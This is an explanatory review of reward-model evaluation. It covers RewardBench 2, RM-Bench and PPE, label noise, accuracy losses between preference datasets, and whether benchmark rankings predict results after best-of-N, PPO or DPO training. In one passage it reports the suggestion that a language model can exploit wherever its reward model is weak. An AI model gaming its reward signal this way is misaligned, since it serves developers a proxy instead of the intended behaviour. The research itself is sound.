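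Malik and colleagues instead built RewardBench 2 mostly from pairs whose answers can be checked. For factual questions, two language models judged each response independently, and the researchers used only responses on which the two agreed. For instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", a program checked whether the response complied. In the safety section, they were cautious where users might disagree about what a model should do, and they checked every example by hand. Filtering and manual checks reduced about 3,000 prompts to 1,865.

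The accuracy ceiling is probably much higher for such labels than for one crowdworker's choice, but a good score on them mainly shows that a reward model can detect errors, irrelevant answers and failures to follow instructions. It is weaker evidence that the model can predict whether an annotator will prefer a short correct answer or a long one.

Malik and colleagues partly fill this gap with 102 prompts that have several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and keeps the gaps between correct answers small. But these prompts don't test how a model handles diverging preferences. A benchmark needs pairs on which annotators disagree to detect a problem that Zhang and colleagues found. Even after training on every annotator's label, reward models gave the two responses in such pairs score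 differences similar to those in high-agreement pairs.

### Noise in training labels

Noise in test labels lowers the measured accuracy of even a perfect model, but noise in training labels may do little harm, because a reward model can learn the majority's choice from labels that are often wrong. If 30 of 100 similar pairs are labelled with the wrong winner, the 70 correct labels still outnumber them. The score difference that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss is then smaller than it would be with no wrong labels, but it has the same sign, and accuracy depends only on the sign.

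In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly swapped winners and losers in four preference datasets and trained reward models from four language models. With 30% of the training labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. As the Bradley-Terry model would suggest, their predicted probabilities moved towards 50% instead of reversing. On UltraFeedback, the probabilities even became more realistic, and the average calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

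Shen and colleagues call all four datasets "extremely noise invariant", which is too strong. The percentages are shares of the best accuracy, and guessing already gets 50%. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 95% of it means 66.5%, a modest loss, but keeping 79% means about 55%, barely better than guessing. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters kept 79% when trained on Anthropic's data and about 93% to 95% on UltraFeedback and LMArena votes.

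Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, ran a similar experiment with graded labels. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on HelpSteer2, whose labels run from −3 to 3, after replacing some labels with random draws from those seven levels. The table shows average accuracy on two benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench without its older test sets. The second column is an estimate, calculated from the three-in-seven chance that a random draw favours the opposite response.

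| Training labels replaced | Winners reversed, approximately | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

The researchers' claim that performance at 25% corruption matches the clean baseline holds on RM-Bench but not on RewardBench, where accuracy fell by almost four points. Some of that drop may be chance. In a separate test, they moved labels up or down by a single level, which can't turn a win into a loss. RewardBench accuracy was 0.808 with 75% of labels moved and 0.846 with all moved, so differences of about four points can arise without a steady effect of noise. The decline at higher levels of random corruption is too large and regular to explain this way.

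Both experiments used random errors, but real annotators can disagree with the majority in a consistent direction. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data and ranked the training pairs by how far the models scored the labelled winner above the labelled loser. On about a quarter of the pairs, the labelled loser scored higher on average. They then trained new models on separate tenths of the ranked pairs. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths were less accurate than guessing on the validation set, and flipping the labels in those tenths improved their accuracy.

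Accuracy below chance suggests a consistent pattern in the labels, as it did for the LMArena model's safety score. Here the pattern is the opposite of the one in most of the dataset. Many of these labels are probably mistakes, since GPT-4 agreed with only 16% of labels in the comparable part of the validation set. But a minority of annotators with a different standard would produce the same result, and GPT-4 might share the majority's standard. Training can average out random errors if there are enough pairs, but a consistent pattern teaches the model a different rule.

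### A high ceiling and a low score

An accuracy ceiling applies only to labels made in the same way as those used to estimate it. Inoshita defines the ceiling relative to a particular group of annotators, guideline, context and set of possible labels. Ushio and colleagues give an example from image recognition. The original labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, came from web searches made before the images were shrunk. People later labelled the shrunken images for another dataset, CIFAR-10H, and were less certain. An image model's error rate on the original labels was lower than the estimated minimum calculated from the CIFAR-10H labels.

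For reward models, the more common problem is that the ceiling is correct but doesn't explain a low score. Röttger and colleagues' detailed guideline produced 93.7% agreement, which would put the ceiling between 94% and 97%, but a model that has learned a different guideline could still score lower.

Suppose the annotator guidelines for one dataset favour brevity and those for another favour completeness. In each dataset, 95% of annotators choose the response that their guidelines favour, and the two sets of guidelines favour different responses on 40% of the pairs. A reward model that has learned the brevity guidelines perfectly would match 95% of the completeness labels on the 60% of pairs where the guidelines agree, and 5% on the rest. Its accuracy on the completeness dataset would be 59%, while the highest accuracy any model could expect there is 95%. More annotators per pair could raise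 that ceiling to almost 100%, but the brevity model's accuracy would rise only to about 60%.

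## How much accuracy is lost between datasets, and how much of the loss comes from the labels?

Reward models usually score lower on a new dataset than on held-out pairs from the dataset they were trained on. Le and colleagues compared six datasets and found that a model trained on one scored on average 5 points lower on a second than a model trained on the second, and up to 14 points lower. Unfamiliar text alone can cause losses of this size. It is still unclear how much a different labelling rule adds, because most experiments change the text and the rule together.

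### Six datasets and their own models

Le and colleagues used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. One of the six, RAIL, has labels that combine several criteria for responsible AI. They trained a separate reward model on each dataset and tested it on held-out pairs from all three datasets in its group. They used two base models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and averaged the results over three random seeds. The tables show accuracy in percent, with Llama first and Qwen second.

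| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic helpfulness | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 / 79.2 | 61.0 / 58.4 | 73.5 / 71.9 |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 67.8 / 65.4 | 72.6 / 71.3 | 71.5 / 75.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 / 69.7 | 64.7 / 63.0 | 77.3 / 77.4 |

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic harmlessness | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
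| Anthropic harmlessness | 72.5 / 72.7 | 92.6 / 93.2 | 90.2 / 87.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9 / 64.5 | 89.3 / 88.1 | 81.2 / 81.5 |
| RAIL | 70.2 / 69.6 | 96.5 / 95.3 | 91.1 / 92.0 |

The Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 was 79.3% accurate on HelpSteer3's test pairs and 61.0% accurate on Anthropic's, a drop of about 18 points. Anthropic's pairs are harder for any model to predict, and even the model trained on them reached only 72.6%, so almost 7 points of the drop reflect a harder test. Disputed labels probably explain some of those 7 points, because each Anthropic label comes from one crowdworker, while Nvidia merged and filtered several labels per pair for HelpSteer3.

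The other 12 points or so are the transfer gap, which is how much less accurate the model is than one trained on the target dataset. In the opposite direction, the Anthropic model lost only about 5 points when tested on HelpSteer3, but its transfer gap was also about 12 points. HelpSteer3 is the easier test, which offset more than half of the gap. Comparing results along a row of the table can therefore make the same mismatch look large or small, so comparing down a column is more informative.

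The transfer gap averages 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. The harmlessness datasets all reward safer responses, so their low average is weak evidence about datasets with opposed preferences, such as LMArena's votes on refusals. The gaps also varied widely within harmlessness. Models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF had transfer gaps of 8 to 10 points on the other two datasets, while models trained on those two were more accurate on PKU-SafeRLHF's test pairs than its own models were. The RAIL models matched more than 95% of PKU-SafeRLHF's labels, so the two datasets' rules can rarely conflict on those pairs.

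HelpSteer3 also has less than a sixth as many training pairs as Anthropic's helpfulness data, which may have made the models trained on it less accurate. But the models trained on Anthropic's data had just as large a transfer gap on HelpSteer3, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation.

### Better training labels close little of the gap

Le and colleagues mainly asked whether a strong model can learn from a weaker one's judgements, as it might have to when people can no longer check its work. They trained a small reward model (1 billion parameters for Llama, 1.7 billion for Qwen) on half of a dataset's training pairs and had it label the other half. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on those labels.

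When tested on datasets they weren't trained on, these 8-billion-parameter models scored 6.4 points lower than models trained on the target dataset. Using the source dataset's original ("gold") labels instead of the weak labeller's reduced the gap to 5.2 points, so more than four-fifths of it remained. "Gold" means only that the labels came with the dataset, and UltraFeedback's gold labels are based on GPT-4's ratings.

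The researchers also tested ANCHOR, a training method that penalises a reward model for moving its internal representations far from those of the original language model. For Llama trained on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR raised accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 54.4% to 61.2%, and on HelpSteer3 itself from 75.7% to 77.6%. Almost 7 points of the original loss could therefore be avoided without changing the training or test labels.

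The same method failed for Qwen. Accuracy rose from 72.7% to 76.1% on HelpSteer3 but fell from 59.4% to 56.8% on Anthropic's data. Changing the strength of the penalty or the layer it applied to didn't fix this. Accuracy on Anthropic's data could have fallen because the two datasets' rules conflict, or because the model relied more heavily on features peculiar to HelpSteer3.

Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish between such explanations with their design. Their datasets may differ at once in prompts, response styles and sources, annotation protocols and preference policies, so the experiments do not separate the effects of these factors or establish that changes in the model's representations are the only cause of the losses. The researchers leave this to more controlled studies.

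The text alone differs greatly in length between datasets. The average preferred response has 389 tokens (words or parts of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. The average prompt has 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic's.

### Losses when the labels stay the same

In an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model trained on English summaries. They took pairs of English summaries and translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. They kept the original labels, so only the text changed.

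| | English responses | Translated responses |
|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 72.3% | 65.7% |
| Translated prompts | 70.3% | 64.4% |

Translating everything lowered accuracy by about 8 points, close to Le and colleagues' average transfer gap for helpfulness. Nearly all of the loss came from translating the responses. In a separate test, the researchers replaced, inserted and deleted words at random, and accuracy fell less than they expected even when the prompts were completely random. This suggests that the reward model's scores depended largely on features of the summaries themselves and little on the text they summarised.

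The experiment assumes that the better English summary is still better after translation. A machine translator can garble one summary more than the other, so some of the original labels may be wrong for the translated summaries. Two English datasets also differ from each other in different ways than two languages do. The result shows that covariate shift can cause a loss of this size, but it can't be used to estimate the covariate shift between, say, HelpSteer3 and Anthropic's data.

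A comparison of two kinds of reward model also suggests that some of the loss has causes other than the labels. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback, Anthropic's data or LMArena votes, and tested each on five other datasets. Averaged over three base models, both kinds reached about 77% on their own datasets. On the other datasets, the explicit models averaged 66% and the implicit ones between 63% and 64%. Both kinds were trained and tested on the same labels, so the implicit models' extra loss of almost 3 points must come from how they represent or learn preferences.

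Lin and colleagues' results also show that a reward model doesn't have to lose accuracy when its training and test labels come from different procedures. With Gemma-2B as the base model, the explicit reward model trained on UltraFeedback scored 74.4% on LMArena votes, and the one trained on LMArena votes scored 74.1%. Training on GPT-4's ratings thus predicted voters' choices as well as training on other voters' choices did, although UltraFeedback is larger, which may have made up for some mismatch. On Anthropic's data, the UltraFeedback model scored only 58.0%, compared with 70.4% for the model trained on that data.

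### Cues that only work in one dataset

A reward model can also lose accuracy because it has learned cues that happen to predict the labels in one dataset. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* looked for such cues in PRISM and Community Alignment by measuring counterfactual memorisation, which is how much a model's performance on a pair depends on having seen that pair in training. For pair $i$, let $p_i$ be the probability that a reward model gives to the labelled winner. Then

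$$\text{memorisation}_i = \mathbb{E}[p_i \mid i \text{ in training}] - \mathbb{E}[p_i \mid i \text{ held out}].$$

If models trained on a pair give its winner an average probability of 0.9, and models not trained on it give 0.6, the pair's memorisation is 0.3. A value near zero can mean that both groups of models predict the pair well or that both predict it badly, so the researchers also analysed the two averages separately.

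The researchers trained the same reward model, based on Llama-3.2-1B, on 25 subsets of each dataset. Each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was held out of the other five. They kept all pairs from one user together, so that a model could not learn a user's tastes from some pairs and apply them to the held-out ones. They then trained a small network to predict memorisation from features of the pairs, such as length, politeness, and whether a response complied with the request.

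In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors was which language model had written each response. The reward models weren't given the names of the 21 language models, but they could distinguish them by style, and they scored some much higher than others. The high-scoring models were mostly the ones that users preferred too. On held-out pairs, the reward models were much less accurate when a user had rejected a response from one of these high-scoring models. They ranked such pairs correctly mainly when the pairs had been in their training data.

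Community Alignment has no such cue, because one language model wrote all of its responses. On this dataset, the reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from annotators with at most a secondary education. The researchers found no difference in these annotators' English or choice of topics that would explain the gap. But nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, so the reward models may have learned patterns that come from how the dataset was assembled.

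In both datasets, the reward models also relied on length and complexity. When users preferred the shorter or simpler response, the models tended to get the pair wrong unless they had trained on it.

Such cues could produce a transfer gap even if the guideline stayed the same, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a reward model judges 60% of pairs by quality, with 80% accuracy, and on the other 40% picks the response whose style it recognises. In the source dataset, annotators prefer that style in 75% of those remaining pairs, so the model's overall accuracy is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 75% = 78%. In a target dataset with responses from other language models, the style doesn't help predict annotators' choices, so the model is right on only 50% of the pairs it judges by style. Its overall accuracy falls to 68%, although every annotator in both datasets follows the same rule. Held-out pairs from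 the source dataset would not reveal the problem, because the cue works on them too.

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* establishes that reward models pick up cues of this kind, but it tested each model only within its own dataset, so it doesn't measure how many points of accuracy are lost between datasets because of these cues. The links between features and memorisation are correlations, and the estimates for individual pairs are noisy because each rests on only five held-out runs.

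### Distinctions missing from the training pairs

A training set can also contain too little information for a reward model to learn the distinctions that matter in the target dataset. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes this problem with two quantities, margin and connectivity.

The margin of a pair is the difference between the two responses' true scores. When it is large, a reward model can estimate both scores poorly and still rank them correctly. Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons pin down scores on the test responses. Let $f$ and $g$ be two scoring functions that the reward model could learn, and let $\Delta f$ be the difference between the scores that $f$ gives to the two responses in a pair. Connectivity is

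$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training pairs}}\left[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test responses}}(f-g)},$$

where the variance is taken over responses to the same prompt and averaged over prompts. The numerator is small when the two functions make almost the same predictions on the training pairs. The denominator is large when they score the test responses differently. The infimum picks out the worst case, so a low $\lambda$ means that at least two functions look alike in training but not in testing.

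Suppose the responses in every training pair differ only in length. One reward function favors brevity, and another favors brevity and correct citations. Both fit the training pairs equally well, but the two functions may rank the responses in a test pair differently when only one response cites a source. Telling the functions apart requires training pairs in which the citations differ, not more pairs that differ only in length.

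Pukdee and colleagues proved a lower bound on accuracy that rises with larger margins and higher connectivity. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on the same UltraFeedback pairs. They relabelled the test pairs with a reward model from Liu and colleagues' Skywork series instead of using UltraFeedback's own labels.

| Training dataset | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
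|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful-harmless | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Reward models trained on Reddit votes were more accurate on UltraFeedback than those trained on either safety-related dataset, even though the Reddit data had smaller margins. The researchers attribute this to coverage, since UltraFeedback consists mostly of general requests. That explanation is plausible, but four datasets are too few to test it well. PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of the connectivity of Anthropic's data and slightly higher accuracy.

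Using a single labeller for the test pairs does not remove concept shift either, because the training labels still came from four different sources. The labels in Stanford Human Preferences and UltraFeedback may differ from the test labels by different amounts. If the researchers had also relabelled all the training pairs with the Skywork model, all four reward models would have learned from one rule, and conflicting guidelines could not have caused the remaining differences in accuracy.

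### Relabelling the target pairs

The most direct way to measure the effect of the labelling rule is to keep the target pairs and have annotators relabel them under the source dataset's guideline. The reward model stays the same, and researchers compute its accuracy with both sets of labels. In an invented case, they might get these results:

| Test pairs | Guideline for the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
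| Held out from the source dataset | Source | 80% |
| Target dataset | Source | 74% |
| Target dataset | Target | 66% |

Accuracy falls by 14 points in total. The first two rows use the same guideline on different pairs, so 6 points of the loss come from covariate shift. The other 8 points come from concept shift, because the last two rows use different guidelines on the same pairs. A better reward model could recover some of the 6 points, but it could recover the 8 only by departing from the guideline it was trained on.

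These 8 points are not the conflict share. If the two guidelines favour different responses on a share $c$ of the target pairs, and the reward model matches the source guideline's label on a share $p$ of those, the change of guideline costs

$$c\,p - c\,(1-p) = c\,(2p-1).$$

With a conflict share of 10% and $p$ = 90%, the model gets nine out of every ten conflicting pairs right under the source guideline and one right under the target guideline, which lowers overall accuracy by 8 points. The loss is the same with a conflict share of 20% and $p$ = 70%. A weak reward model therefore makes the conflict look smaller, because its mistakes under the source guideline are sometimes correct under the target guideline. The relabelled pairs show the conflict share directly, without a reward model.

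To isolate the guideline's effect, a study could randomly assign annotators from one pool to the source or target guideline, as Röttger and colleagues did with hate speech, and have both groups label the same target pairs. The groups should use the same scale, number of annotators per pair and merging rule. If the new labels under the target guideline differ from the dataset's original labels, the guideline alone can't explain the original labels. Simply adding a new set of labels to the old ones wouldn't isolate the guideline's effect, because the new annotators might be more careful, or there might be more of them per pair, and either could change accuracy even if the guideline had no effect.

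Several labels per pair are also needed to tell whether the model is weak or the labels are disputed. The 6 points attributed to covariate shift might arise because the responses in the target pairs are closer in quality, so people disagree about them more under the source guideline. For example, if the accuracy ceiling falls from 92% on the source pairs to 86% on the target pairs, that fall could account for all 6 points, and the reward model may have transferred perfectly well.

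The effect of the guideline can be measured more precisely than the effect of new text, because the guideline comparison uses the same pairs on both sides, while the text comparison uses two different sets. With 1,000 pairs per test set and a conflict share of 10%, the 95% interval would be about 6 to 10 points for the 8-point guideline effect and about 2 to 10 points for the 6-point text effect.

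The split can also depend on which pairs the annotators relabel. If they labelled the source pairs under the target guideline instead, accuracy might fall from 80% to 76%, so 4 points of the loss would come from concept shift and 10 from the change of text. Both results would be correct, because the two guidelines may conflict more often on the target dataset's prompts, for instance if more of them ask for medical advice. Relabelling the target pairs is the more relevant test for a team that wants to explain a low score on the target dataset.

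### Estimating the split without new labels

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a statistical method that avoids the cost of relabelling by using existing labels. The method, distribution shift decomposition (DISDE), compares the two labelling rules only on inputs that are common in both datasets.

Let $P$ be the source distribution, $Q$ the target distribution and $S$ a distribution over the inputs they share. Let $a_P(x)$ and $a_Q(x)$ be the model's expected accuracy at input $x$ under the source and target rules. The drop in accuracy is then the sum of three terms:

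$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_P[a_P]-\mathbb{E}_S[a_P]}_{\text{source to shared inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[a_P-a_Q]}_{\text{change of rule}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[a_Q]-\mathbb{E}_Q[a_Q]}_{\text{shared to target inputs}}.$$

The first and third terms come from covariate shift, and the second comes from concept shift. The first is large when the target dataset contains more of the inputs on which the model was already less accurate. The third is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in its training data. Relabelling simplifies the calculation because all target pairs are shared inputs, so the third term is zero.

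DISDE needs labelled examples from both datasets and a second model that estimates which dataset an input came from. DISDE gives more weight to inputs that this model cannot clearly assign to one dataset. If both datasets contribute the same number of examples, a source input with an estimated 50% chance of coming from the target gets 50 times the weight of one with an estimated 1% chance.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data. A model that predicted employment from people's characteristics was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. DISDE attributed much of the loss to a difference between the states in how those characteristics relate to employment. Cai and colleagues had deliberately created this difference by leaving out education, which affects employment and differs between the states. When they added education, a new model trained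 on West Virginia data was 70% accurate in Maryland.

Preference datasets also have missing variables of this kind, such as the annotator's guideline, the annotator's identity and the user's reason for asking, which can't be determined from the text of a pair. DISDE would count a difference in any of these as concept shift, so even a large middle term would not prove that the guidelines conflict.

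Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, applied DISDE more widely, to tabular data such as census records. They assembled 172 pairs of source and target distributions from eight datasets and found that changes in the relationship between inputs and labels were the most common kind of shift. They expected strong shifts of this kind to be less likely in language data unless the labels were very noisy. That expectation is reasonable for tasks such as identifying an article's topic, where the right answer hardly depends on who asks, but it is less convincing for preference data, because a guideline can change what "better" means.

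Neither study includes reward models. The main obstacle to using DISDE on reward models is that the preference datasets may share too few inputs. Preferred responses in HelpSteer3 are on average seven times as long as those in Anthropic's helpfulness data, so a model could often tell the datasets apart from length alone. The estimate would then rest on a few unusual pairs, such as short HelpSteer3 responses and long Anthropic ones, where the guidelines might conflict more or less often than elsewhere. Representing each pair by a few features would increase the overlap, but it could also hide differences in the text and make covariate shift look like concept shift. For datasets this different, annotators would still have to relabel at least a sample of the target pairs.

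## Do reward models keep their ranking when the benchmark or the annotators change?

Reward models that differ greatly in quality usually keep their order when the benchmark or the annotators change, but models of similar quality often don't. The high correlations that researchers report between benchmarks come partly from including very weak models.

The ranking of reward models matters because their raw scores differ so much between benchmarks. Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B reward model scored 93.9% on the original RewardBench and 64.2% on a set of crowd votes. A developer who only has to choose between two reward models could ignore this difference if the same one scored higher on both.

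### Where three benchmarks get their labels

Most prompts in RewardBench 2, including those on safety, have one good response and three worse ones. Malik and colleagues based most labels on correctness or a written rule. The final score is the unweighted average of the scores in six domains. For mathematics, the researchers used the answer that most sampled solutions reached and then checked every example by hand. For the "focus" domain, they generated the worse responses from slightly rewritten prompts. For example, when a user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, one of the worse responses describes the bombings' environmental effects.

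In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write both the right and the wrong response in most pairs, so that a reward model could not pick the better one by recognising the output of a stronger model. They used unit tests and reference answers to determine which responses were right in code and mathematics. For general questions, GPT-4o inserted factual errors and people checked them. The safety labels follow a rule about which requests a model should refuse.

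Each RM-Bench response also comes in three styles (short, long, and long with headings and lists), which gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the "hard" comparisons, the wrong response has the more elaborate style. The top reward model in the original study got 89.0% of the easy comparisons right and 46.6% of the hard ones.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with two parts. The first part consists of 16,038 votes by 6,120 LMArena visitors on responses from 20 language models. The researchers removed conversations that a moderation program flagged as harmful, which probably took out many of the disputes over refusals. The second part contains 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 responses from a single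 language model, and an automatic check marks each response right or wrong.

### Seventeen reward models from one laboratory

Malik and colleagues tested 17 reward models on all of these benchmarks and calculated Pearson correlations between the scores. A Pearson correlation of 1 means the scores on two benchmarks lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relation. The benchmarks based mainly on correctness correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with each other, and RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.89 with the crowd votes.

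These figures may understate how much the choice of benchmark matters. The researchers trained all 17 models themselves, using three closely related language models and two collections of preference data. They deliberately trained three of the models on flipped labels, to have some bad models for comparison. Those three scored 41%, 22% and 6% on RewardBench 2, while the other 14 scored between 50% and 73%. A few very low scores can produce a high correlation even if the benchmarks disagree about all the other models.

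The last column below recalculates the correlations from the published scores of the other 14 models.

| Compared with RewardBench 2 | Source of its labels | All 17 models | Without the three bad models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench | Mixed, with manual checks | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| RM-Bench | Correctness and a refusal rule | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| PPE, correctness | Automatic checks | 0.95 | 0.81 |
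| PPE, crowd votes | LMArena visitors | 0.89 | 0.46 |

The correlation with crowd votes falls by almost half, to 0.46, and removing the weakest of the remaining models lowers it further, to 0.14.

Any correlation depends on how much the models differ, so the lower figures are not the "true" correlations. The 14 models' accuracies on the crowd votes lie between 59.5% and 63.5%, so small random errors can change their order. The lower figures are still more useful to a developer, who is usually choosing between decent models and does not need a benchmark to rule out one trained on flipped labels.

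### Reward models from different developers

The scores Liu, Zeng and colleagues published for eight earlier reward models show a different pattern. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlate at 0.80 with their scores on the PPE crowd votes, but at about zero with their scores on RM-Bench. InternLM2-20B-Reward came last of the eight on RewardBench 2 but third on RM-Bench. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 came fifth on RewardBench 2 and last on RM-Bench.

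Eight models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.7 for the correlation of zero, and from about 0.2 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.80. The models are also not fully independent, because several share training data or a base model. The comparison still gives good reason to doubt that benchmarks based on correctness always rank reward models alike. Liu, Zeng and colleagues advise against judging a reward model by a single benchmark.

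A reward model with a large enough lead can stay on top when the benchmark changes. An 8-billion-parameter model that Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained beat all eight earlier models on each of seven benchmarks. It led the best of them by only 1.3 points on the original RewardBench, where scores were already above 90%, and by 7 to 19 points on the other six.

The order can also change within one benchmark. On all the PPE crowd votes, Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward came tenth of 14 reward models with 59.3% accuracy, just behind a baseline model that favours long responses. On the votes where the shorter response won, it came first with 62.7%, while Starling-RM-34B fell from third to twelfth with 39.2%.

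This subset exaggerates the effect of a change in annotators because it contains only votes for the shorter response, which no realistic group of annotators would choose every time. But the reversal shows that a ranking is most vulnerable to a change that consistently favours a quality on which the reward models differ. Similarly, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct was 14th overall in the original RM-Bench study but had the highest accuracy of the top 20 on the hard comparisons, where a preference for elaborate style leads to the wrong answer.

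### Reward models in use

If benchmarks rank reward models differently, a developer could trust the one that best predicts how well a reward model works in practice. Which benchmark that is depends on what the reward model is for.

Reward models are used in best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to questions from seven tests. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. This correlation may be lower among good models alone, because the 113 models varied widely in quality.

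RewardBench 2 scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. The researchers used the 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model that had not yet gone through RLHF, with PPO, a common algorithm. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Nine reward models that shared its lineage and had learned from similar prompts all raised the average by nearly the same amount, to between 59.5 and 60.7, although their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8% to 68.7%.

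Reward models built from another language model did worse, even when they scored higher on the benchmark. The first three reward models in the table used the same training data and settings and differed mainly in their starting model.

| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, another run | Tulu | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
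| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The last model had the highest benchmark score of all 17 and was the best at picking responses, yet training with it barely improved on the starting point. Training with one of the flipped-label models, which scored 42% on the benchmark, gave a better result (56.4). Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct come from the same base model and differ only in their later training.

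The matched comparison makes it likely that lineage matters, and the problem persisted when the researchers changed a training setting. They did not establish the cause, but they found that reward models slightly favour responses from the language model they were built from, which may contribute. They recommend applying a top-ranked reward model's training recipe to one's own language model instead of using the top-ranked model directly. All of these experiments trained the same language model, so the size of the effect for other language models is unknown.

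### Popularity as the outcome

Frick and colleagues instead evaluated reward models by human votes on language models trained with them. They had nine reward models score the same 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and built a set of preference pairs from each model's scores. They then trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on such pairs. LMArena visitors cast 12,190 votes on the resulting language models.

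The best of the nine trained models scored 1216 on LMArena's rating scale and the worst scored 1172. With that gap, the better model wins about 56% of the time. The original Llama model scored 1178, and training with four of the nine reward models did not improve on that.

Accuracy on the PPE crowd votes predicted these ratings best. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77, which rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model mainly by its weakest prompt categories. They suggest that a language model can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings.

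A reward model's ability to rank whole language models barely predicted how well a language model trained with it would perform. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy of 14 reward models on individual votes, yet its ranking of the 20 language models was the closest to the voters' ranking. The language model trained with it finished near the bottom. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* proposes that accuracy may suit tasks that rank individual responses, such as training, while rank correlation may suit tasks that rank models.

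In this experiment, a "better" model is one that LMArena's visitors preferred. Visitors to the site cast both the benchmark's votes and the votes on the trained models, and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts also came from there, so it is not surprising that the benchmark's votes predicted the trained models' ratings better than the correctness scores did. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, the votes became slightly less predictive, but the correctness scores predicted the ratings as well as before. A developer who wants a model to give accurate medical advice has little reason to prefer the votes to the correctness scores when choosing a reward model.

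The correlation also depends on two related reward models, Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, which came first and second on both accuracy and ratings. A calculation from the published scores gives a correlation of about 0.71 between accuracy on all the votes and the ratings across all nine models, but only about 0.28 without these two.

Other studies of this kind are small too. Liu, Yao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and results after PPO, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. But they tested only four reward models, each on three kinds of task, and the 0.55 was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares three benchmarks of personalised preferences, whose rank correlations with downstream results were 0.09 to 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.03 to 0.37 for PPO. These values are consistent with a comparison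 of six reward models, and with so few, even 0.37 could easily be chance.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

These comparisons all change the prompts and responses as well as the labels. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, changed only the annotators. Jha used the MultiPref dataset, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of responses from six language models, and selected the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups preferred opposite responses on 9.2% of these pairs, and on another 14.4% one group called a tie while the other picked a winner.

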